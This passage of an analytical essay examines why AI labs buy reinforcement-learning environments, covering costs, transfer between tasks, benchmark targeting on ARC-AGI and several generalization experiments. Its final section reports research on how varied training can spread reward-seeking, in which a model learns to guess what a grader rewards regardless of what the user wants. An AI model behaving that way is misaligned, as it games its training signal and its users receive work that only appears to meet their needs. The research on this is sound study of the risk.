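3. The lab makes 64 attempts at the task, as DeepSeek did for R1, which costs $480.
4. It reuses the task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

The $15 is the price at which the lab could have sold the computing, so it is higher than what the lab pays. ryan_greenblatt thought the markup could easily be a factor of three, which would bring the cost down to $800. He also expected labs to train on many smaller tasks with shorter rollouts. By his own estimate, a hard software task would use between $10 and $1,000 of computing in a single training run.

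More recent prices could raise or lower the figure, depending on the model. Sacra lists output prices per million tokens of $10 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. With the other assumptions unchanged, the cost per task would be $1,600, $3,200 and $8,000, respectively.

The joint cost of a task is its price plus the computing that trains on it. The price is a very different share of that cost at the two ends of the range that founders reported:

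| Price of the task | Share of joint cost with $2,400 of computing | Share with $800 of computing |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 8% | 20% |
| $2,000 | 45% | 71% |
| $20,000 | 89% | 96% |

A $200 task is cheap compared with the computing spent on it, but a $2,000 task costs nearly as much as that computing, even on Mechanize's high estimate. Including a copy of a complex product adds to the price, and the $600,000 package of 300 tasks works out at $2,000 per task with the software included. The claim that environments are cheap therefore holds mainly for simple tasks or tasks that a lab reuses many times.

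### Why a $200 task can be expensive

Erdil and colleagues argue that it would be a false economy for a lab to insure itself by buying a huge number of tasks from the bottom of the price range, cheap as they are. They see tasks and computing as complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is good. In their view, a poor $100 task would limit the value of the $2,400 spent on training with it.

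Suppose, using invented success rates, that a model learns something from one in four $200 tasks, because the rest are broken, too easy or open to reward hacking, and from nine in ten $2,000 tasks. On purchase price alone, the lab would pay $800 for each useful cheap task and about $2,200 for each useful expensive one. If it also spends $2,400 on compute for every task, useful or not, those figures rise to $10,400 and about $4,900. The cheap tasks would then cost less per useful task only if more than 53% of them were useful.

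The argument assumes that the lab trains on every task to the end, but the lab could try each one first. Eight rollouts cost $60 at Mechanize's rate, and if all eight fail or all succeed, the lab can set the task aside. But a trial won't easily catch a grader that a model can exploit, since such a grader may produce the same mixture of high and low scores as a good task.

Mechanize predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their best models. Five months later, in January 2026, the usual price was still $200 to $2,000. ryan_greenblatt had thought the prediction was at least ten times too high for the average environment, although he agreed that some good ones would be worth that much. Too little is known about later prices to say who was closer.

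Buying environments as insurance costs more than the vendor's invoice, because the lab also pays for the computing to train on them. A lab that buys a $200 task it doesn't expect to need, and trains on it anyway, spends $2,600 in total. Even if the computing is already under contract, using it this way costs the lab money unless the machines would otherwise be idle. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was buying extra computing on short-term commitments that, as Nolan quotes from the filing, cost "significantly more" than its long-term deals. Any capacity used for a pointless task could have replaced some of that extra computing.

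A lab could also buy an environment as insurance and use it only if the finished model turned out to need it. The purchase price would then be the full cost of the insurance. But sellers of environments find that models outgrow them within months, so the insurance would not last long.

### How total spending depends on transfer: an illustration

A lab that buys every environment worth its price won't necessarily spend more when transfer is narrow, even though it then has to cover every kind of work separately. A simple calculation with invented values shows this.

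Suppose AI could do 1,000 types of job. A model that did all of them well would earn the lab *V* = $10 billion, or $10 million per type. An environment costs *p* = $300,000.

If transfer is narrow, each environment makes the model good at one type of job and does nothing for the others. Each environment costs $0.3 million and brings in $10 million, so the lab buys all 1,000 and spends $300 million.

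With broad transfer, every environment improves the model a little at all 1,000 types, and later ones add less than earlier ones. Let *N* environments be worth

*V*(1 − e^(−*N*/*k*)).

Here *k* sets how quickly the gains accumulate. After *k* environments the lab has 63% of the $10 billion, and after 3*k* it has 95%. A smaller *k* means stronger transfer. The next environment adds about (*V*/*k*)e^(−*N*/*k*), and the lab should stop buying when this has fallen to the price *p*. Solving for *N* gives

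*N* = *k* ln(*V*/(*kp*)).

For *k* = 100, *V*/(*kp*) is $10 billion divided by $30 million, or 333. Its natural logarithm is 5.81, so the lab buys about 581 environments.

| Transfer | Value of the first environment | Number bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $10 million | 1,000 | $300 million |
| Broad, *k* = 100 | about $100 million | 581 | $174 million |
| Broad, *k* = 300 | about $33 million | 1,413 | $424 million |
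| Broad, *k* = 1,000 | about $10 million | 3,507 | $1.05 billion |

Broad transfer lowers spending in the second row and raises it in the last two. It can raise spending because each environment helps with every type of job. When transfer is narrow, the 1,001st environment adds nothing, since every type of job already has one. But if transfer is broad and *k* is 300, a lab with 1,000 environments is still missing 3.6% of the total value, or $357 million. The next environment adds about a three-hundredth of that, or $1.2 million, which is four times its price, so the lab keeps buying.

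An outsider who saw only the total would learn very little about transfer, because at *k* = 194 the lab would buy about 1,000 environments for $300 million, just as it would if transfer were narrow.

The ranking also depends on assumptions that nobody can check. If each type of job needed five environments, the lab with narrow transfer would spend $1.5 billion, more than any other lab in the table. If *p* instead included 300 tasks at $1,000 each and $2,400 of computing per task, it would be $1.32 million, and the lab with *k* = 300 would buy 969 environments, slightly fewer than the lab with narrow transfer.

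The same numbers apply to the insurance argument. A lab certain that transfer is broad, with *k* = 100, would stop at 581 environments. For a lab that thinks transfer is probably broad but isn't sure, the 1,000th environment is worth about $10 million multiplied by the chance that transfer is narrow, since it adds almost nothing if transfer is broad. That exceeds the $0.3 million price whenever the chance of narrow transfer is above about 3%. So a lab that is 95% confident of broad transfer buys 1,000 environments, as many as a lab that is certain of narrow transfer.

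This result depends on the low price. If an environment cost $12 million, far more than any reported price, a lab certain of narrow transfer would buy none, because each would bring in only $10 million. A lab certain of broad transfer with *k* = 100 would still buy 212, for about $2.5 billion. Heavy buying at very high prices would therefore be evidence for broad transfer, the reverse of what Patel inferred in 2025.

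### After the first order

Insurance explains a first order much better than it explains years of growing orders, because a lab can use the first order to find out how far training transfers. In the illustration, a lab that wasn't sure about transfer could buy 100 environments for $30 million, train a model on them, and test it on the other 900 types of job. The model would show no improvement on those jobs if transfer were narrow, and 63% of the possible gain if *k* = 100. Real results would be less clear, but labs have been training on purchased environments since at least 2025 and can run this kind of test at any time. By now, their purchases should depend mostly on what they found.

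A defender of the insurance argument could answer that the uncertainty returns with every new model. The results from GPT-2 suggested that model size matters as well as variety, so a lab can't assume that a much larger model will transfer as its predecessor did. That seems right, and it would justify continuing to buy some environments as insurance, but it doesn't obviously justify buying more each year unless the lab has more to lose. Anthropic does have more to lose, because its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it was in the same months of 2025.

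Orders could also grow simply because spending on computing grows. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in those nine months, 4.3 times the figure for the year before. If a lab kept its spending on environments at a fixed proportion of its spending on computing, a $100 million budget would become $430 million without any change in what the lab believed about transfer. Erdil and colleagues expect labs to increase spending on environments and computing together, because good tasks keep the computing from going to waste.

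ryan_greenblatt doubts that labs can do this quickly. There is already an industrial process for buying more computing, he points out, whereas it is hard to increase spending on environments very fast and still spend it well. The sellers' experience supports him. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers required. A lab might therefore spend $400 million in a year when it would gladly have spent $800 million, because nobody had another $400 million worth of good environments to sell.

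## The view that the purchases aim at benchmarks and paying customers

A lab can want an environment without having an opinion about transfer. It may want a better score on a famous benchmark when it launches its next model, or want the model to work well in the software its customers already use.

### Environments inspired by tests

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, thinks the first motive helps explain why models with excellent scores still make basic mistakes. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologizes again and brings back the first. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with the same models' results on difficult evaluations, or "evals".

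Sutskever offered two explanations. The "more whimsical" one was that RL makes models too single-minded. The other was about how labs choose RL environments. In pretraining, a lab has little to choose because it uses all the text it can get, but for RL somebody has to decide which environments to make. Sutskever had heard that every company has a team producing them, and he thought these teams inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals" because they want the model to look good at its release.

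His explanation also depends, as he says, on models generalizing poorly. If they generalized well, practice inspired by a coding test would make them better programmers, and the source of the inspiration wouldn't matter much. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. He said models resemble the first student because labs train them on every competition problem they can find and then on artificial variations.

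Patel joked that the researchers were the real reward hackers. He thought a lab could respond either by adding environments that reward good judgment about a codebase as well as contest results, or by looking for a training method that makes practice in one environment improve performance elsewhere. A lab that took the first course would keep buying environments to fill the gaps left by earlier purchases.

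Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, was blunter a month later in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks, called training on the test set "a new art form", and said that teams in the labs "inevitably" build environments similar to the benchmarks they want to beat.

Neither man gives figures. Sutskever was passing on what he had heard, and Karpathy doesn't name a lab or an environment. Both describe the labs' own teams, which could do this without buying anything. Their remarks are decent evidence that the practice exists, but not that it explains much of the spending.

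### How a lab can train for a hidden test

Like the volunteers who copy benchmarks onto the open hubs, a lab can reuse a benchmark's format and grader, so it mainly needs more tasks of the same kind. Test makers often keep some tasks secret so that a model can't memorize the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a lab could get around this. The foundation runs a series of reasoning tests, and the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. A lab could prepare for them as follows:

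1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The lab trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then starts again.

After a model has trained on millions of puzzles, most of the hidden test puzzles will resemble ones it has practised, so it could score well with only narrow transfer.

The foundation believes this has happened to both tests, either incidentally or intentionally. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the test nor any colours, but it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used in the official puzzles. Its training must therefore have included ARC material. However, the public puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model could have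 learned the colour code from ordinary web text. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that they can't tell whether the overlap was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

In one earlier case, the lab disclosed some of its training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI trained the version of o3 tested in December 2024 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize publishes that set for people to learn from, so OpenAI broke no rule, and training on 300 puzzles is very different from training on millions of look-alikes. But ARC Prize hadn't tested o3 without this training, so it couldn't say how much the puzzles helped.

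Training on imitations of a benchmark's tasks doesn't always improve results on the real ones. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes attempts to train open models on artificial ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On 18 inputs from real public puzzles, the fine-tuned models each solved between one and three and the base model solved two, but the test was too small to rule out a modest gain. The team that won the foundation's 2025 contest also made heavy use of artificial puzzles. It scored 24% on the hidden test, compared with 17% for the runner-up, though it relied on other techniques too.

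One collection from the same project contains 95,993 artificial puzzles, which would have cost about $19 million at $200 each. One training run used 36,000 artificial puzzles and about 1,000 real ones, and took 48 hours on a single consumer graphics card. A lab can therefore target an easily copied benchmark without buying any environments. Purchases should show signs of targeting mainly for benchmarks that involve complicated software or expert judgment, such as tests of office work.

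A contract for imitations of a named benchmark would be more direct evidence than any of this, and so would a fall in scores when the test makers write new questions of the same kind. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 late in 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. That drop doesn't show that labs had trained for the old test, because ARC-AGI-3 uses a different kind of problem.

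### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. To score a level, the human baseline's number of actions is divided by the player's and the result is squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, half of which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models. The foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

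Scores on the hidden games rose very quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize published the May figure in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

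The last two columns differ because of the test setup, not training. In the standard setup, a model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's adapted setup makes similar changes, but these can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. Both of those scores come from the standard setup, so the model itself must have improved.

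It is not publicly known whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize's analysis covers how Astra plays, not what it trained on. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, and called the robustness of its new skill "THE key question". OpenAI had a motive to score well. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the company as declaring the age of human-level AI on the basis of the 99.9% score. But every lab has a motive to do well on a prominent test, and that motive doesn't show how OpenAI got its score.

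Skill at programming is another possible explanation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to about 95% with no change to its weights, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99%. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the public games are easier and the team kept the better of two results where the first was poor. Still, they suggest models already had much of the necessary ability before Astra and weren't using it.

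Astra seems to apply it without being told to. It kept notes in its own code-like shorthand, and when ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs such as a maze solver for the game it was playing. Its score is an example of broad transfer, from software to unfamiliar games, if Astra learned to do this mainly from coding tasks, but of narrow transfer if it learned from thousands of grid games.

The scores don't show which of these happened, because systems prepared for the test also do well. According to ARC Prize (2026), a team called Tufa Labs had the leading open entry in June, a small model that treated each game as a coding problem. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the final ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup, but the competition used different hidden games and different conditions.

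A better test would use unfamiliar games with different controls and no grid. If OpenAI had prepared Astra specifically for ARC-AGI-3, most of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol should disappear on those games. OpenAI points out that Sol, the older model, had completed Pokémon FireRed and won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended. Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score was therefore a poor measure of its ability at games, and some of Astra's improvement on the standard setup may come from better note-taking.

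TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), from a Brazilian technology site, reported that users were complaining of faults in the model that had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This resembles the mismatch Sutskever described a year earlier, but it could occur without anyone targeting the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a model can excel at them and still be unreliable at work that has neither.

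### Practising on the customer's software

Even a lab that was certain of broad transfer would still have reason to buy environments for the programs its customers use. Suppose a job in an accounting program takes 20 steps, and a mistake at any step spoils it. Through practice in other programs, a model that has never used this one gets each step right 98% of the time, so it completes 0.98^20, or 67%, of the jobs. If practice in the accounting program raises the rate per step to 99.5%, the model completes 90%.

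Those 1.5 points per step would save about $142,000 a year for a customer that runs 1,000 such jobs a month and pays $50 to repair each failure. A thousand customers like this would save $142 million a year. At the prices given earlier, a copy of the program with 300 tasks, plus the computing to train on them, would cost about $1.32 million. The lab would recover that within a year if it could charge these customers 1% of what they saved.

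Practice on other software can teach a model generally useful habits, such as checking its totals before saving, but it may not teach the model that a particular program locks an invoice after approval or rounds tax line by line. As transfer improves, a larger share of the remaining errors should come from such program-specific details.

The example overstates the gain for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes, because one wrong step would no longer ruin the job. But models are still far from perfect at office work, and customers would pay for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

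The same launch page shows which customers OpenAI has in mind. It describes Astra updating records in a customer database, and its demonstrations include Excel, the business-reporting tool Power BI, a tax return and the formatting of a legal document. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, has the heading "A new standard for professional work" and puts professional documents ahead of computer use and coding. These pages advertise what the models can do but don't link those abilities to particular training environments. The hundreds of website copies that OpenAI bought for ChatGPT Agent are more closely tied to a product, because ChatGPT Agent works on websites.

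The customer motive can coexist with Amodei's stated aim of generalization. A copy of Salesforce can both add variety to a training run and prepare the model for work at the many businesses that use Salesforce.

### What each motive implies about transfer

Training for a benchmark pays best when transfer is narrow. The following scores are invented, for a lab deciding whether to buy look-alikes of a test:

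| | Score after general training | Score with look-alikes added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer is broad | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Transfer is narrow | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

If transfer is broad, training on other work has already taught the model most of what the test measures. A lab that paid heavily for environments resembling the test would therefore seem to expect the second row, which makes benchmark targeting partly a version of the narrow view. But five points can decide which model leads a ranking on launch day, and a lab might pay for them whatever it believed about transfer. A lab can also target only tests it knows about. It can prepare for OSWorld 2.0, but only broader transfer will help it on a test that someone invents next year.

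Benchmarks are also too few to account for the reported spending. If a lab bought 1,000 look-alike tasks for each of 50 benchmarks, at $2,000 per task, it would spend $100 million, a tenth of the sum that Anthropic's leaders discussed.

Serving paying customers could justify much larger orders than benchmarks could, because there are far more products in use than prominent benchmarks. But this motive is consistent with either belief about transfer. A lab that expects narrow transfer would buy a replica of an accounting program because its model would be hopeless at using the program without one, while a lab that expects broad transfer would buy the same replica to raise the share of jobs its model completes from 67% to 90%. *ARC-AGI-3* presents something close to the narrow view and predicts that companies will first automate work where the return on investment is positive, but someone who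 expects broad transfer could predict the same.

The motive behind a purchase is often impossible to determine, because a copy of an office program could both raise a lab's OSWorld score and please its customers. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's progress, lists "benchmaxxing" and "usemaxxing" separately among the things that may be mixed up with real gains in general ability. The difference matters most to paying customers. A firm that needs its invoices processed gets the full benefit of the model's practice on its accounting program, even if the model learned nothing there that it could use elsewhere.

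## Whether training on such environments carries over to other tasks

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training an open model in some environments and testing it in others. In most of these experiments, training a model to use one set of software tools also makes it better with tools it wasn't trained on. There is less evidence that training on tasks from one occupation helps in a very different one, and training on a single subject can make a model slightly worse at other things.

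### DeepSeek's generated environments

The experiment in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is probably the closest to what frontier labs do, because DeepSeek trained a large model in nearly two thousand environments. An AI agent built them. Given a kind of task, such as planning a trip, the agent worked in four steps:

1. It gathered relevant data from the web and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote tools for using the data, such as a function that returns all the hotels in a city.
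3. It wrote an easy task, a program that solved the task using only those tools, and a program that checked the solution.
4. It made the task harder in stages, adding tools when the existing ones weren't enough.

One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan together. A program can check an itinerary instantly, but finding a valid one takes a long search. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, leaving 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a random sample of 50 generated tasks, the earlier model V3.2-Exp solved 12% at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%, so there was still much room for improvement.

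To test transfer, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had finished SFT but not RL and trained it with RL on the generated tasks alone, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. It then tested the model on three benchmarks whose tools had not appeared in the RL training. τ²-Bench simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a phone company. MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark test work with outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The trained model improved substantially on all three. V3.2-Exp, whose RL training used only code and search environments, showed no such improvement.

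Both sides of the debate can cite this result. Skill at coding and searching evidently didn't carry over to general tool use, which is what believers in narrow transfer would expect. But practice in many small synthetic environments did carry over to unfamiliar tools, which is what Amodei hopes for. A lab that took the result at face value would want many kinds of environments in order to produce transfer.

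The comparison has weaknesses. V3.2-Exp is an earlier model, so DeepSeek didn't train the same starting model in two different ways. The lab also doesn't say that the two models received the same amount of RL. It shows the results as curves without printed scores, so the size of the gain is hard to state. The tests may also resemble the training more than they appear to. DeepSeek's environments include trip planning and τ²-Bench includes an airline, and in both the model has to look up records by calling functions and follow a list of rules. A model that had only become more careful about calling functions in the right order would do better on all three benchmarks.

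DeepSeek doesn't rely on transfer between kinds of work when it trains the model it releases. It uses RL to train separate specialists in six areas: mathematics, programming, logic, general tool use, software engineering and search. If it expected mathematics training to produce a good search agent, it would have less need for a search specialist. The specialists then produce training examples for a single final model. After training on these, the final model is only slightly worse than each specialist in its own area, and a round of RL on a mixture of tasks closes the gap. One model can therefore hold all six skills without much interference, but this doesn't show that the skills help one another.

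### One simulated computer shop

Surge AI, which sells environments to labs, trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a single detailed environment (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*). The model, which has 357 billion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time, learned to do customer support for a fictional seller of computer parts. The environment contains more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranty policies and stock levels, and 23 tools for working with them. It also reproduces flaws found in real companies' systems, such as conflicting timestamps and searches that return ten results without indicating that there are more.

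In one task, the model checks whether the parts a customer has chosen fit together. It should find that the case is too small for the motherboard, recommend another, and calculate the new total. An expert wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a judging model determined which ones an answer met. The training score was the share of criteria met, but in the final test the model passed a task only if it met all of them.

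Surge split the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. GLM 4.6 went through the training tasks once, with 16 attempts at each. Surge then tested the model on the held-out tasks and on outside benchmarks. The last column below, calculated from Surge's scores, gives the change in the odds of success (successes per failure). Odds make it easier to compare a hard test with an easy one, where a gain of a few points can remove half of the remaining failures.

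| Test | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 1.7 |
| τ²-Bench, shop customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% | 1.5 |
| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 1.3 |
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 2.1 |
| Toolathlon, varied work in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 1.5 |

The model improved most on Corecraft's own tasks when measured in percentage points, but about as much elsewhere when measured in odds. The τ²-Bench result is the least surprising, because that benchmark and Corecraft both involve customer service for a shop. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures a basic skill that nearly every Corecraft task uses.

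Toolathlon is a better test of broad transfer. Its 108 tasks include managing clusters of servers and grading students' assignments. The trained model solved about 27.7 tasks per run, compared with 20.3 before training, a gain of 7.3 (allowing for rounding). Eleven of the tasks are about online shops, and the trained model solved about 3.3 of those. Even if the original model had solved none of them, at least four of the extra successes came from other kinds of work. Toolathlon also checks what the model did in the software, so a model that had only learned to get high scores from Corecraft's judging model would have gained nothing.

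The model seems to have learned persistence more than facts about computer parts, and persistence would help in almost any program. On Toolathlon it averaged 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration and checking. It also became more consistent, solving 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

Surge has a commercial interest in its main conclusion, that realistic, expert-made environments produce skills that transfer. The experiment doesn't test that conclusion, because the team didn't train the same model in a cheaper or less realistic environment. Perhaps training on any thousand tasks with tools would have improved the model as much. The team lists that comparison as future work, along with longer training and other models. The team also gives Toolathlon results by category only for the trained model, so readers can't see which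 kinds of work improved.

### When practice in one subject hurts others

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) tests a model every 100 steps during RL training on mathematics, both in mathematics and in other fields. After the first 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.74 percentage points in mathematics and fallen by 0.31 elsewhere. The model's odds of success were 1.10 times their original value in mathematics and 0.99 times elsewhere. Both changes grew with further training, then levelled off after about 600 steps, when the model had seen every training problem once.

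The early loss is tiny, and mathematics problems are a poor stand-in for the environments that labs buy. They need no tools, so a model gets no practice at recovering from a failed search or noticing an incomplete list. The result fits a comment by one of the founders Barber and Denain cite, that mathematics tasks carry over less well than others. If the same pattern holds for Corecraft, which Surge tested only at the end of one pass of training, a second and third pass could raise the Corecraft score while reducing the gains on Toolathlon. Testing at several points during training would show whether this happens.

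Liu and colleagues found that scores in unseen environments can fall as training scores rise. They also found that transfer depended most on how much information the model has to process at each step and how much planning the environment demands. They estimated the planning demand from how often a model reaches the goal before RL and how many steps it takes. Realism was not a main factor. Training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared models better for the science experiments in SciWorld than training on the more realistic household chores in ALFWorld did.

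This conflicts with Surge's explanation but not necessarily with its results. Corecraft is realistic, but it also gives the model a lot of information and requires long sequences of steps. If Liu and colleagues are right, an unrealistic environment that required as much reading and planning might have produced the same gains on Toolathlon. A lab would still need the realistic version to make its model good at customer support.

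They also found that SFT before RL helps a model keep skills it would otherwise lose, but weakens transfer to subjects missing from the SFT examples. This may matter even more for interpreting the labs' purchases, because labs do use purchased environments to produce SFT examples. Suppose a lab uses recorded work from 50 programs for SFT. The model keeps those skills through RL but does worse in a fifty-first program than it would have without SFT, so the lab buys an environment for that program too. The narrow transfer would then be partly a result of the lab's own method, but an outsider could easily mistake it for a permanent limit of the technology.

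Liu and colleagues also found that letting a model think step by step during RL is crucial for preserving its performance in other subjects, even where it doesn't raise the training score. DeepSeek switched this thinking off in its transfer test, so its generated environments may produce more transfer than it measured.

### Adding tasks and adding environments

The experiments at DeepSeek and Surge expand training in different ways. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes collecting more attempts, writing more tasks for the same environment, and building more environments. An environment counts as new only if the model interacts with it differently, for example because it offers different actions or the same actions have different effects. If Surge had replaced the computer parts with bicycle parts and kept the 23 tools, it would presumably have added tasks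 without adding an environment.

By that standard, Surge's model practised in one environment and still improved at unrelated work, so transfer doesn't require a large number of environments. Using many could still be more efficient. A researcher could test this by using the same amount of computing to train one model on, say, 100,000 attempts spread over ten environments and another on 100,000 spread over a thousand, then comparing the two on unfamiliar software, which neither DeepSeek nor Surge did.

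Other groups have trained on generated environments and reached conclusions similar to DeepSeek's. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes RL in 1,000 synthetic environments, each backed by a real database, so an order stays cancelled once the model cancels it. The trained agents did better in unseen environments on three tool-use benchmarks. This result supports DeepSeek's, but the benchmarks also test tool use, so it provides little evidence about transfer to less similar tasks.

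*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection here, with 6,800 environments from 100 fields, 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks. A language model simulates the software, returning what each tool would plausibly have returned. The team recorded attempts at the tasks and trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on the recordings. The models improved on several tool-use benchmarks, including some that use real online services. This is some evidence that models can learn more than the quirks of a simulation, though Castellani and colleagues conclude only that the skills "may transfer to some real environments".

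Their models learned by imitation, so the experiment is evidence about SFT, not RL. The same is true of AgentScaler, a family of models from *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), which left RL to future work. These models learned general tool use in simulated environments and then specialized in particular domains. They beat other open models of under a trillion parameters on three tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-Bench. But the result is hard to interpret, because much of their success may come from practice in domains close to the tests.

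More environments don't always produce a better model. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results than strong competing methods while using significantly fewer synthetic environments and training examples. Its system builds environments from real online resources and identifies which tools depend on one another, as when a program must find a customer's number before it can look up an order. Training examples can then require the model to infer steps that the instructions leave out. The comparison suggests that the number of environments is a poor measure of what a model can learn from a collection, though it doesn't isolate the effect of that number because the competing methods differ in many ways.

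Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, offer an explanation for why labs need so many environments. They think current models are bad at solving new problems by combining skills they already have. A model might read an invoice and look up a price in a contract, yet fail to check 400 invoices against a contract. Unless models get better at this, they argue, "every new domain will demand its own investment" in training data. Patel took a similar position in 2025.

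Zhang and Khattab expect a better harness to help training carry over to other tasks, without a new kind of model. In their harness, a model breaks a large problem into pieces and passes each piece to a new language model call. Checking 400 invoices becomes 400 small jobs, each of which resembles something in training. Counting complaints in 10,000 emails also starts to resemble counting defects in 10,000 inspection reports, because the steps are the same and only the contents differ. They report that after training with such a harness, what a model learns carries over to longer problems and other subjects.

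Researchers may not be able to measure how far training on an environment carries over to other tasks without also specifying the harness. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this, since a different harness greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any training. A lab that improved its harness might need fewer environments, even if its models' weights generalized no better than before.

### Unwanted habits can carry over too

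Training on varied environments should favour whatever behaviour scores well in many of them, which may not be what the lab wanted. A model could get better at the work, or at guessing what a grader will reward and doing that regardless of what the user wants. AI safety researchers call the latter reward-seeking. It is broader than reward hacking, because a reward-seeking model may do the task honestly whenever honest work scores best.

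*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explores a related mechanism with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

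change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*.

In biology, *z* is how strongly an individual shows a trait and *w* is how many offspring it has. Their covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. In RL, attempts at a task take the place of individuals, and training reinforces attempts with high scores. A trait that often appears in high-scoring attempts will therefore spread, even if it did not cause the high scores.

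The researchers first showed this in a very simple artificial system. The reward depended on a hidden measure of how good each action was, and a separate trait was only correlated with that measure. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no action showed the trait to begin with, training could not produce it. They then tested the equation in RL on small language models.

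A calculation with invented numbers shows why variety could matter. Suppose a model can get a high score in each environment either by using a trick that works only there or by using a general habit of working out what the grader checks. At the start, each trick is 100 times as common in its own environment as the general habit. Each batch of training multiplies the weight of a rewarded strategy by 1.1, and the lab can run 100 batches.

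If the lab spreads these over *K* environments, each trick benefits from 100/*K* batches, while the general habit benefits from all 100. At the end, the weight of the habit divided by the weight of a trick is

0.01 × 1.1^(100 − 100/*K*).

| Environments (*K*) | Batches in each | Habit's weight relative to a trick's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.2 |
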